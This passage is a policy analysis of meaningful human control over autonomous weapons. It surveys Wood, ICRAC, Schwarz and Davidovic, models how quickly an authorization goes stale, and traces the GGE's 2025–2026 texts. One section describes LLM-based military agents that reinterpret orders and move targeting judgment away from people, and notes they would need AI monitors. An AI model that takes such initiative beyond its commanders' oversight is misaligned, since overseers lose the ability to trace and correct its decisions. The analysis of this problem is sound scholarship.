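The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Decisions made in advance can't count as control in that sense. The paper calls it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them to meet such a requirement, and proposes "meaningful human command" as the goal instead. The philosopher Nathan Wood keeps the word "control" but denies that it requires supervision.

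### Wood's case for replacement

Wood (2026) defends the use of some weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Control is a relation between a person's choices and what a machine does. Being present at the controls is not enough, as Roff and Moyes also argued.
2. A person can also have control without being present. Someone who sets a thermostat in the morning controls the temperature of the office all day.
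3. Armed forces already rely on control of this kind. Soldiers can't steer a grenade, an artillery shell or many fire-and-forget missiles after release, and an anti-tank mine explodes long after they have left. Few people think this alone makes such weapons wrong to use.
4. Users of an autonomous weapon can narrow its possible results beforehand through their choice of hardware, place, time and target parameters.
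5. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do, and limit it accordingly, the weapon carries out their intentions. Wood calls it a "will-extending" system.

He concludes that an unsupervised weapon can be under meaningful human control. He thinks a rule requiring direct human control of every attack would amount to an undeclared ban on such weapons, and would also forbid many existing missile defenses.

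Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Commanders can therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. They can require all the sensors to agree before it attacks, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where even a tank produces little vibration. Hardware sets firmer limits, since a weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a tall building. Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, Wood says people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but not in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

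The weapon might still hit a bulldozer. Wood compares this to a soldier throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. If the grenade kills civilians, that doesn't mean the soldier had no control over it. Wood even holds that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it criminally.

That example shows a drawback of Wood's definition. Campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" to separate acceptable uses of force from unacceptable ones, but by his definition the reckless shooter has it too. We therefore learn little about whether anyone should use a weapon from knowing that it is under control. Wood largely accepts this. He says he is not necessarily arguing in favor of such weapons, and he assumes competent users who act in good faith and weapons that do not learn in the field.

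Autonomous weapons are also less like simpler weapons than the comparison suggests. A soldier with a grenade picks the building, and the grenade explodes seconds later. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) points out that with an autonomous weapon, sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place after people have made their decision. A mine is a closer match, because whoever lays it doesn't know what will set it off or when. But mines are not a reassuring precedent, because many states have banned the anti-personnel kind.

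Wood argues only that distance by itself does not destroy control, and he grants that users will probably need more precautions as the time and distance between a weapon's release and its impact grow. It is therefore important to know how quickly a judgment made in advance goes out of date.

### The case for a judgment at the time

ICRAC, the scholars' group that wants limits on these weapons, raised the problem in a statement that Peter Asaro delivered at the GGE in March 2019. ICRAC (2019) warned that the complexity of military planning could "throw a smoke screen" over whether people had assessed every target. It wanted commanders and operators to judge the validity of every attack "at the time of that attack". It repeated its demands for full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort, and asked that people be able to react to anything that has changed since the planning. It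 also wanted a person to take an active part in every attack, with enough time to think about the target, the need to attack it and the likely harm.

ICRAC was not defending the loop vocabulary, which it considered too simple.

The Minab school strike, in which several offices failed to correct outdated target data, supports the warning. But a long planning process doesn't have to hide such a failure, because an investigator can ask who assessed a particular target and what they knew about it. By contrast, when a munition finds its own target after launch, nobody has assessed the particular vehicle it attacks.

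Two legal rules make this more serious. The first is the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Someone who can't stop a weapon can't carry out this duty. Those who think judgment in advance can replace judgment at the time of attack can reply that the duty applies only once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful, and that gunners don't break the law just by firing a shell they can't recall.

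This reply is convincing for a shell that lands within a minute, but much less so for a munition that circles for a day. An army could then avoid the duty by making sure it learned nothing after launch, which would hardly count as constant care. Designers could make the munition break off when it detects a red cross, for example, but this only covers changes that they foresaw and that its sensors can detect.

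The second rule is proportionality, which depends on facts that can change within minutes. A family may park beside a missile launcher, or the launcher may fire its last missile and become less valuable to destroy. The legal test compares "expected" harm with "anticipated" advantage, so commanders are judged by whether their forecast was reasonable, not by what actually happens. But the test doesn't settle how old the forecast may be, and a commander who could easily have obtained a newer one has a weaker excuse for relying on the old one.

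Governments debated the same problem at the GGE on September 1, 2026, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Ireland warned that a determination made once, before activation, "becomes progressively less meaningful" as the weapon keeps operating. It wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout, but without requiring constant direct control. The United States held that measures taken before use can count as control, and that the law requires good-faith judgments based on the information available at the time. Switzerland accepted that control can come before use, but said that a prior assessment is not enough by itself and that armed forces must also implement the necessary technical and operational limits.

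Delegates also disagreed about whether a weapon counts as autonomous if people have already chosen its specific target. Israel thought it did not, because a human has made the critical judgment. Brazil objected that operators might still know nothing about the circumstances of the attack. Singapore replied, in effect, that nobody can determine those circumstances exactly, since the weather may change and the enemy may react. It proposed that planners take the "anticipated circumstances" into account.

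The dispute remains open. In November, states agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument, according to *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

### How quickly an authorization goes stale

A simple model puts numbers on Ireland's point. Suppose a commander authorizes an attack because there are launchers in a valley and no civilians near them. If these facts change at a constant rate of *k* per hour, the chance that they all still hold after *t* hours is

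*e*^(−*kt*).

With *k* = 0.05, there is about a 5% chance of a change in any one hour. The facts then have a 90% chance of still holding after 2 hours, but only a 30% chance after 24. The rate matters as much as the time, as these invented values show:

| Place | *k* per hour | After 2 hours | After 24 hours | Time until the chance falls to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar in an empty desert | 0.001 | 99.8% | 98% | about 51 hours |
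| Launchers in the valley | 0.05 | 90% | 30% | about 1 hour |
| Trucks on a busy road | 0.5 | 37% | almost 0% | about 6 minutes |

The last column comes from solving the formula for time, which gives *t* = −ln(0.95)/*k*. Under these assumptions, Wood's position looks reasonable for the desert, and ICRAC's demand for a judgment at the time of attack looks reasonable for the road.

Wood could also object that some changes do no harm, because the weapon will detect them. Suppose that 0.03 of the valley's rate of 0.05 comes from launchers leaving and 0.02 from civilians arriving. If the launchers leave, the munition finds nothing and doesn't attack, provided nothing else fits its target profile. So only the arrival of civilians matters, and the chance that none have arrived after 24 hours is 62%, compared with a 30% chance that neither change has happened. That still leaves a 38% chance that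 civilians have arrived, and the munition can't detect them.

The model can also include a supervisor who checks the scene just before the strike. Suppose the supervisor notices four out of five changes and approves every attack for which the facts still hold. After 24 hours at the original rate, the facts will have changed in about 70% of cases. The supervisor will miss the change in 14% of all cases and correctly approve the 30% in which nothing has changed, so about a third of the approved attacks will rest on outdated facts. After 2 hours, the share is about 2%.

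An unsupervised munition limited to 2 hours would act on outdated facts in about 10% of cases, so it would do better than a supervised one that had circled for a day. A tight time limit can therefore help more than a late check by an imperfect supervisor. Using both is better still, so the valley case favors the view that advance judgment should supplement judgment at the time of attack.

Facts don't change at a constant rate. For example, children leave school at about the same time every day, so a staff officer who knows the timetable can predict that change better than the formula can. Facts can also change back, and a change doesn't always make an attack unlawful.

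### What supervision does to judgment

The calculation also assumes that the machine does not affect the supervisor's ability to notice changes. Elke Schwarz denies this in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She objects to treating weapons as mere tools that people use once they have made up their minds. In her view, a system's display, speed and suggestions influence what its users notice and which actions they consider.

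She draws on Noel Sharkey's distinction between the quick, automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks and slower deliberation. Working with a fast computer encourages automatic reasoning, which tends to make people suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. Training and experience might help, but frequent software updates can prevent operators from learning how a system fails.

Operators also know less about a machine's recommendation than about a commander's order. An operator who knows a commander's background may have grounds to challenge an order that seems prejudiced, but operators usually don't know comparable details about the data behind a recommendation. Speed makes this worse, because a system that predicts what will happen next can make its suggestion seem urgent. Schwarz doubts that people can exercise morally adequate control under these conditions, and fears that they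 will gradually lose their skill in making moral decisions.

Reports from Gaza suggest that human supervision can be very poor. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent only about 20 seconds on each, too little time to learn much about a person's life. The reported error rate was 10%. But West Point cadets in the experiment rarely switched to wrong advice, so poor judgment is not inevitable. Workload, training and design probably matter a great deal.

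Schwarz's argument also weakens ICRAC's remedy, because adding a supervisor may achieve little if working with the system impairs the supervisor's judgment. Wood makes a related point about "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over their judgment, though he thinks good design and training can prevent this. His main example is software that recommends targets. An operator who defers to such software may have less control than a commander who plans an unsupervised attack, because the commander must think about targets, bystanders and limits in advance.

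This compares a hurried supervisor with a careful planner, but planners can be hurried too, and they may get their target lists and traffic estimates from similar software. ICRAC could answer that a 20-second approval doesn't meet its condition that people have enough time to think. Meeting that condition would mean approving fewer targets or employing many more people, and armed forces that want AI for its speed are likely to resist both.

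### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who criticized the "wider loop", take a middle position. They want a person to be able to catch failures that would endanger civilians. They also want someone to remain criminally responsible for unlawful attacks, and people rather than machines to make decisions about life and death. They think these aims call for different levels of control in different situations, and adapt a scale from Sharkey:

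1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

Their default, human choice of each target, corresponds to levels 1 and 2. The veto they would accept for missile defenses is level 4, and the final check on a planned target is level 3. States could agree on exceptions to the default in the form of "bridge rules", which link the required level to what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works.

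Level 3 might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, because the person can still check whether anyone is surrendering or wounded. Loitering, learned behavior and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, which is a reason to prefer levels 1 and 2.

They reject level 5 unless the area and time are so restricted that the choice of targets clearly belongs to a person. They would accept it, for example, for a group of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Britain's Brimstone missile is a harder case, because in one mode it searches for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn. That mode didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. This supports setting the level according to the circumstances,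 though it doesn't show that the original mode would be unacceptable everywhere.

Under the default, governments that want less supervision have to argue for it. That makes sense for the valley and the road in the staleness model, where an authorization expires quickly. But attacks on the desert radar would have to wait for an agreed exception, which could take years.

Like the loop terms, the scale also has the weakness of ranking weapons by what the operator does. An operator who spends 20 seconds choosing from a software-generated list meets the default at level 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent such empty compliance by separately requiring understandable displays and training on the system's limits. Those requirements matter at least as much as the level, because without them level 2 could be a good example of what Wood calls will-offloading.

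### Agents that interpret their orders

All these positions assume that people can set rules in advance and that the machine will then apply them. Jovana Davidovic, who earlier doubted that choosing a single target differs morally from marking out an area, thinks some newer systems undermine this assumption. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) discusses agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These agents can use tools, such as databases and sensor controls, and have a memory of earlier steps. They plan, act and check the results until they reach their goal.

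She is mainly concerned about agents that combine intelligence from many sources or help manage a battle. It is unclear how far armed forces have got with these uses, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to support everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful and also move decisions away from people:

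- **Initiative.** The agent can decide when to gather more data and when to ask a person. If tree shade once changed the apparent color of an enemy vehicle, it might accept a less certain identification the next time.
- **Interpretation.** A commander might say that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent then works out which sensor readings count as evidence.
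- **Goal-directed behavior.** Given an order to maintain air superiority over an area, the agent divides it into smaller tasks and changes their priority when a new aircraft appears.
- **Dynamic memory.** The agent may have rated an area low-threat six hours ago, then raise the rating because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush.

Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation for what happened. One objection is that people still exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent. She replies that the agent interprets and revises their instructions so much that the developers' and commander's intentions may not explain why it led to an attack on one target and not another.

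Davidovic rejects another objection, that a person can still make the final decision. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. She also thinks people could not supervise such an agent in real time, because it handles too much data too quickly. They would need another AI system to watch it, and would then be judging whether the agent was working properly rather than whether the target was right.

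The argument is strongest when an agent selects the evidence that people see, and weaker when fixed limits constrain the agent. Davidovic herself recommends keeping some controls outside the language model's interpretation. If a separate program blocks every strike outside a 4 km² area, for example, the commander's choice of area still limits where strikes can happen, whatever the agent concludes. But the program doesn't determine what the agent treats as a launcher inside that area. Davidovic also admits that it is still an open question how far human judgment can be from an outcome before it stops mattering.

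She considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. Instead, she recommends better testing and oversight, and wants governments to stop relying on human judgment where it has become "window dressing".

Wood's argument can still hold despite this challenge, but for fewer systems. He already excludes weapons that learn in the field, and the same exclusion should probably apply to agents, because what is in an agent's memory can change its behavior even if engineers never retrain its language model. A less obvious problem arises when a commander uses an agent's traffic estimate to plan a mission for a simple munition. The munition may do exactly what the commander intends, but what the commander intends now depends on which evidence the agent selected.

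Lifecycle accounts that rely on planning are therefore the most exposed. Ekelhof's distributed control and Umbrello's military organization allow a pilot to decide little because many people have already examined the target. If an agent does most of that work, those people may judge the target only by reading the agent's summary. Hughes's layers are also at risk. They are meant to limit a weapon's freedom to what the law allows, but an agent may reinterpret the instructions that set those limits.

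Under Trabucco's test, the agent could count as controlled even where human decisions no longer explained its choice of target, because those decisions would still affect its behavior. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions work better. An agent that can follow plain-language instructions might respond to more moral reasons than a fixed target profile does, which would help it meet the tracking condition. But it would fail the tracing condition if no person could understand what it was able to do.

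Even Roff and Moyes's demand for a human legal judgment on each attack would not be enough, because a commander could consider every attack carefully and still never see the most important evidence.

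## How weapons rules change when they cover the lifecycle

Many proposed rules for autonomous weapons assign the human's duty at the moment of attack. One common version requires a human to approve each engagement. It places no duty on the contractor who labels a truck as a missile launcher, or on whoever chooses the evidence the commander sees. A rule that covers these people must specify who owes each duty, what evidence shows they have met it, and what counts as a breach.

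### One rule rewritten as eleven duties

The table shows the short rule for the launcher-hunting munition rewritten as one duty for each stage of its lifecycle. The duties are invented, and a real treaty would need more careful wording.

| Stage | Duty | Duty-holder | Evidence | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | State what the weapon is for and where it must never operate | Defense minister | Signed decision | No decision, or a program that ignores it |
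| Requirements | Set a maximum error rate for each kind of civilian vehicle likely to be nearby | Head of procurement | Requirements document | A single overall accuracy figure |
| Data collection | Record where pictures came from and keep every label, including disagreements | Manufacturer's data manager | Data records | A discarded label or unknown source |
| Software training | Justify the threshold for the traffic expected | Chief engineer | Signed threshold report | A new threshold without a new report |
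| Testing | Test the version that units will use, including on look-alikes | Head of the test unit | Report with version number | Units receive an untested version |
| Legal review | List the conditions for lawful use and the changes that require a new review | Senior reviewing lawyer | Written opinion | No opinion, or no conditions |
| Fielding | Put every legal condition into the manual and training | Officer who approves the weapon for service | Manual checked against the opinion | A missing condition |
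| Rules of engagement and limits | Set area, time, target type and number of strikes from current intelligence | Mission commander | Dated order and traffic estimate | A missing limit, or an estimate more than a day old |
| Activation | Confirm that the limits are loaded and the facts still hold | Operator | Log | Launch without the check |
| Attack | Approve each target, unless an internationally agreed exception applies | Operator | Picture shown, time taken and answer | Attack without approval or an exception |
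| Review after use | Investigate wrongful strikes and suspend faulty versions | Investigator outside the unit | Published findings | No inquiry, or continued use of a faulty version |

The tenth duty keeps the original rule but leaves room for exceptions, such as attacks on radars in an empty desert.

The strike on the concrete-pump truck shows what the other ten add. Under the short rule, the army was in breach because nobody approved the strike. It could have complied by showing an operator an icon marked "launcher" for two seconds, and the driver would probably still have died. Under the longer rule, the army had committed four breaches before the munition took off. Engineers had discarded a label, version 6 had reached units untested, the manual lacked a legal condition, and the traffic estimate was three weeks old. An auditor could have found the first three in an office before anyone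 was hurt.

The longer rule is also fairer to the operator, who is the person most likely to take the blame under the short one.

### What becomes harder to verify

A rule that depends only on whether a weapon can attack without a signal from a person is easier to check than one that covers the weapon's lifecycle. But a software update could add or remove that ability overnight.

The army or its supplier writes and keeps most of the documents that serve as evidence of compliance with the longer rule. A foreign inspector who wanted to check the labels would need the training data, which is often both a military and a trade secret. An army could also backdate a traffic estimate after a bad strike. Sending a time-stamped copy to an outside body before each mission could prevent this, but few armed forces would want to share their plans.

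More duties also mean more mistakes by inspectors. If an inspector checks all eleven duties and wrongly finds a breach in 5% of checks, a fully compliant army has a 43% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹¹). Likewise, if real lapses are independent, an army that meets each duty on 95% of missions would meet all eleven on only 57% of them.

A treaty with many duties has to separate breaches that require a state to stop using the weapon, such as using an untested version, from those that only need correcting, such as filing a form late. Otherwise almost every state will be in breach, and governments will stop taking findings of a breach seriously.

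### The GGE's text of December 2025

Governments have been working on a lifecycle text of their own in the GGE. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. From 2024, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft that delegates revised from session to session. The version of December 18 is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its measures cover much of the lifecycle:

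- **Limits on scale.** States should restrict target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. They should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.
- **Changes and stopping.** The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a way to disable or destroy itself.
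- **Legal review.** States should review new weapons, and also modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.
- **Control across the lifecycle.** States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout. The text devotes one line to this and doesn't explain what such control means at the design stage.
- **Testing and training.** States should test weapons, including in realistic simulations, and train commanders and operators.
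- **Bias.** States should prevent or reduce bias in data, as well as automation bias, as much as possible.
- **Accountability.** Responsibility cannot pass to machines. States must have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

The text prohibits some uses outright, such as attacks whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, but most of the lifecycle measures are only things that states "should" do. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to remove the words that set these measures apart from legal obligations, so that the measures could become the basis for legal rules.

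Two clauses covered earlier stages of a weapon's lifecycle. Under one, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a few kept for training and countermeasures. Under the other, the prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of these weapons.

The text covers many of the same stages as the eleven duties but leaves out most of the detail. It addresses nearly everything to "States", seldom specifies evidence, and sets no pass mark for tests or maximum area. Some of this is normal, since treaties usually leave states to decide which official does what. But without specified evidence or thresholds, another government would struggle to show that a state had broken a rule.

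### What the adopted report kept and lost

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus at the end of its last session, officially on September 4, 2026. Delegates had stopped the clock that evening, and according to Human Rights Watch, the session actually ended in the early hours of September 5.

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" and said it had lost, among other things, the references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair presented the report at a preparatory meeting the following week and said it contained a broad range of measures for reducing risk at various stages of the life cycle, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

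The two accounts are compatible. Human Rights Watch lists words that negotiators took out, while the chair describes measures that stayed in. A legal review before adoption is a lifecycle duty even in a text that never mentions design. The changes from the December text look like this:

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Adopted with an added phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
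| Making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Chair removed the clause on September 3 |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Removed |
| Number of engagements | Among the limits on scale | Missing from a draft discussed on September 2 |
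| Legal review of new weapons | "Should" | "Must", but according to each state's own obligations |
| Review of modifications | "Should" | United States and Russia sought its removal on September 3 |
| Testing and understanding | Tests and training to understand capabilities and effects | Requirement that people can understand use and anticipated effects |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | In the July draft, but removed from the adopted report |
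| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account" | Softened to "should", then removed |
| Accountability | Responsibility stays with people; internal investigations | Measures on responsibility and accountability kept |

The December text did not contain predictability or the three related terms. Negotiators added them in 2026 and then removed them, so the adopted report is no weaker on these points than the December text.

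Much of the meaning of the four lost terms may survive in other clauses. On September 2, a delegate from Utrecht University looked for each one in the draft, according to the United Nations transcript. The requirement that people can anticipate and understand a weapon's effects covered predictability and much of explainability, and the measures on testing and data bias dealt with reliability. Traceability had the least support elsewhere, so the delegate proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, detailed enough to review how a weapon had functioned. Traceability is therefore probably the most serious loss of the four, since the inquiry into the pump-truck strike depended on such a log.

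Human Rights Watch also objected that the report narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL. The chair's summary used the slightly wider phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". Under either wording, the human-control clause no longer refers to international law in general, as it did in the December text. This matters if police forces acquire such weapons, because human rights law governs police use of force.

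Losing the clause on making and transferring weapons weakens lifecycle control more than losing any of the four technical terms. It was the December text's only outright restriction on a state's conduct before use. Without it, a state could comply with the GGE's text while building and stockpiling a weapon it could never lawfully fire. Legal review should expose such a weapon, but a review only obliges the state to reach a finding and doesn't directly forbid it to keep the weapon.

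### Which weapons the report covers

The definition determines which weapons these measures apply to. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted version, which covers a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated".

The chair thought the two phrases meant the same. EJIL: Talk! questions this, because a loose network of sensors and software can operate together with a weapon without anyone having designed it as one system. A drone camera or a data-analysis program might then count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could feed information into an attack, and it might need its own legal review. That would help lifecycle control, because a program that estimates civilian traffic can affect a strike as much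 as the munition's own software. But lawyers could hardly review every combination in a network that changes by the hour.

The report also excludes some weapons whose targets people have chosen. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that "specific group of targets" in that exclusion means a group that the people behind the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. The report still covers a weapon that receives only a class of targets and identifies for itself which objects belong to that class.

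This definition covers the launcher-hunting munition, because its commander specifies launchers in a valley rather than a particular launcher. It would not cover the drone swarm sent against a tank formation, at least until the tanks scatter. After that, whether the swarm is covered is as unclear as it is under the Pentagon's directive.

### Who wanted the changes

On September 2, the United States and Russia asked to delete the clause on design, development and use, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia thought the clause repeated the one on legal reviews. The United States found it unclear what the clause required states to do, and objected that telling them to take legal obligations "into account" weakened those obligations.

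The American objection has some merit, since a ban must be obeyed, not merely taken into account. A stronger verb would have met the objection, but Turkey said it could accept only "should".

The United States also opposed the phrase "across the life cycle" in the clauses on legal review and testing. Its delegate argued that testing is itself part of the life cycle, and that the phrase treats a weapon as though it were a person. Besides these drafting complaints, the delegate made the more substantial objection that no rule of IHL requires states to understand a weapon in the abstract, and said the text should therefore tie testing to the rules on attack. Ireland and Pakistan were willing to consider that change. Switzerland was too, but pointed out that a measure introduced with "should" can also go beyond existing law.

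Several states objected to the clause on predictability. Russia found the terms unclear but offered to help define them. Israel was especially concerned about the word "traceable". Turkey argued that no learning system can be completely predictable and wanted the word "adequately" added.

Pakistan gave the fullest defense of the clause. It argued that people can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if its behavior is predictable, and that their judgment is useful only if the weapon then consistently behaves as predicted. Investigators also cannot hold anyone accountable unless they can trace and explain what happened. Pakistan accepted that absolute predictability is impossible and was open to qualifying the clause.

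The vague terms could also have been clarified. A delegate from Nottingham University offered a definition for each one, according to the United Nations transcript of September 3. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behavior. By then the chair had dropped "explainable" as a compromise. That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole clause, and Israel agreed. The group adopted its report the next night without the terms.

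The chair removed the clause on making and transferring weapons because of a problem with its wording. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening existing obligations, as the chair explained in another United Nations transcript. Turkey had asked for the clause to be deleted because of its effects on defense planning, procurement and industry. Germany, Ireland, Austria and others regretted the deletion but did not block consensus, and Germany said it still considered the issue an integral part of future negotiations.

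The dispute over modifications matters most for software. The December version covered any change with a significant effect on how the weapon identifies targets. Russia thought a separate clause on modifications was redundant. The United States had offered a narrower version, which would cover changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter when forces may lawfully use it. Version 6 of the munition would have met the December test fairly clearly, because engineers had retrained its recognition software. Under the American test, an official could more easily have called the update minor, since nobody yet knew that it changed where the munition was safe to use. Brazil nevertheless saw the American wording as a possible way forward, and the chair left the matter for further work.

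Turkey set out its reading of the report in a statement a few hours before adoption. It joined consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. In its view, every "must" applies only to the extent of a state's existing obligations, and control does not require constant human direction in every phase of use. Turkey also insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. That position would prevent foreign inspectors from checking two of the most important stages in the lifecycle. Turkey's statement doesn't bind other states, but it suggests how hard it would be to agree on verification.

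### Two more years

The report, which is not a treaty, recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the text and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that more deliberation would not settle the disputes of the final week. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought states should choose their own forms of human control.

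Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are about 55% of the 128 parties the chair mentioned, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. The conference gave states two more years to develop an instrument but left its legal status open, so the duties they refine in that time could turn out to be voluntary.

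Work on lifecycle rules also continues outside the GGE. In *Responsible by Design* (2025), the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) called on armed forces to build legal and ethical limits into AI systems from the beginning and maintain them throughout the lifecycle. Governments discussed the subject at a REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, but the United States and China did not endorse the summit's declaration.

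Two American proposals from 2026 address different parts of the lifecycle. In January, Deveraux proposed defining human judgment throughout the engagement process, not only at the moment of firing. In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, a bill on design and safety requirements. The first approach would cover the commander who relied on an old traffic estimate, but probably not the engineers who threw away a label. Design requirements could cover the engineers, though an American law would not apply to other countries' weapons.

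Governments can also impose lifecycle duties as buyers, without waiting for a treaty. A SIPRI briefing during the GGE's March session described procurement as the phase in which states put their conditions into practice, according to the session page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. In this phase, states specify how people and the machine will interact, conduct legal reviews and arrange checks.

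### Whether lifecycle duties constrain attacks

Critics can object that lifecycle duties let a state claim control over a weapon without giving up any attack it wants to make. The state could complete the required testing, review, training and documentation and still use the weapon wherever it chose.

Russia's conduct at the GGE gives the objection some support. Russia asked to delete the clause that applied the prohibitions to design, and proposed adding a sentence from the group's 2019 report that requires states to consider the risk of civilian casualties during design, development, testing and deployment. A government that opposes new restrictions could easily accept this requirement, because it could still take the risk after considering it.

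Qualifiers can have the same effect. The September 3 draft added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on exercising human judgment. Sri Lanka warned that the change could turn a legal duty into a "discretionary operational preference" and might excuse unmonitored attacks whenever fighting became intense. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would pick and choose among the control measures.

Suppose an army wants to send launcher-hunting munitions over 100 km² of farmland for 24 hours. With the traffic and error rate assumed earlier, and enough ammunition, it should expect about 24 wrongful engagements. The army can still meet most of the measures in the December text. Its lawyers have reviewed the weapon, its testers have run simulations, and its operators have had training. The mission has a perimeter, a time limit, a target type, a cap of 30 strikes and a named commander who will answer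 for it.

The only obstacles are the prohibitions, including the one on attacks whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. An honest commander would probably not proceed, since 24 wrongful strikes are hard to reconcile with the duty to spare civilians. But the army makes the estimate and judges its own compliance.

The objection is largely right about duties that only require a procedure. But it also applies to the short rule, because an army can claim control when an operator approves a target every few seconds, so both kinds of rule need a condition that stops an attack.

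The ICRC's August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* combines the two approaches. It calls the lifecycle requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful, but finds the draft incomplete without two further limits. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces or armed groups would acquire them.

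The second limit would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service before the weapon strikes. Under this limit, an army could not use the munition against trucks it believed the enemy had borrowed from a haulage firm, however well the munition had performed in tests.

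Both limits rule out whole kinds of attack, and the ban on targeting people would bind designers as well as commanders. An inspector could check them partly from the target profile, without reconstructing every decision in the weapon's history. The limits would also forbid some attacks that might otherwise be lawful, such as one on a group of soldiers far from any civilians.

Neither limit would stop the mission over the farmland, because missile launchers are military by nature. A single maximum area would not work either, since 4 km² might be needlessly strict at sea and far too large in a town. A better stopping condition would combine two of the eleven duties. The legal reviewers would cap the expected number of wrongful engagements per mission, and the commander would have to record an estimate and cancel the mission if it exceeded the cap. A cap of 0.08 would forbid the 24-hour mission,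 but the army could search 4 km² for two hours instead. Commanders could still understate the traffic, but investigators could compare the recorded estimate with the surveillance pictures the staff had at the time.

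## How civilian AI rules divide oversight between makers and users

European Union law already contains both kinds of rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a short rule about whether a person made the decision. The AI Act of 2024 contains a longer set of duties for the people who build and use a system. The Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not apply to the launcher-hunting munition. But it deals with many of the same problems in civilian life, for example in hiring software.

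### One hiring system under two rules

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 3,000 applications for 30 jobs and buys software to rank them. The software company trained it on the records of successful employees, few of whom had taken a long break from work. The software therefore gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers. A recruiter interviews the top 150 applicants and rejects the other 2,850 without reading their applications.

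Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Explicit consent is one exception, but someone who consents can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

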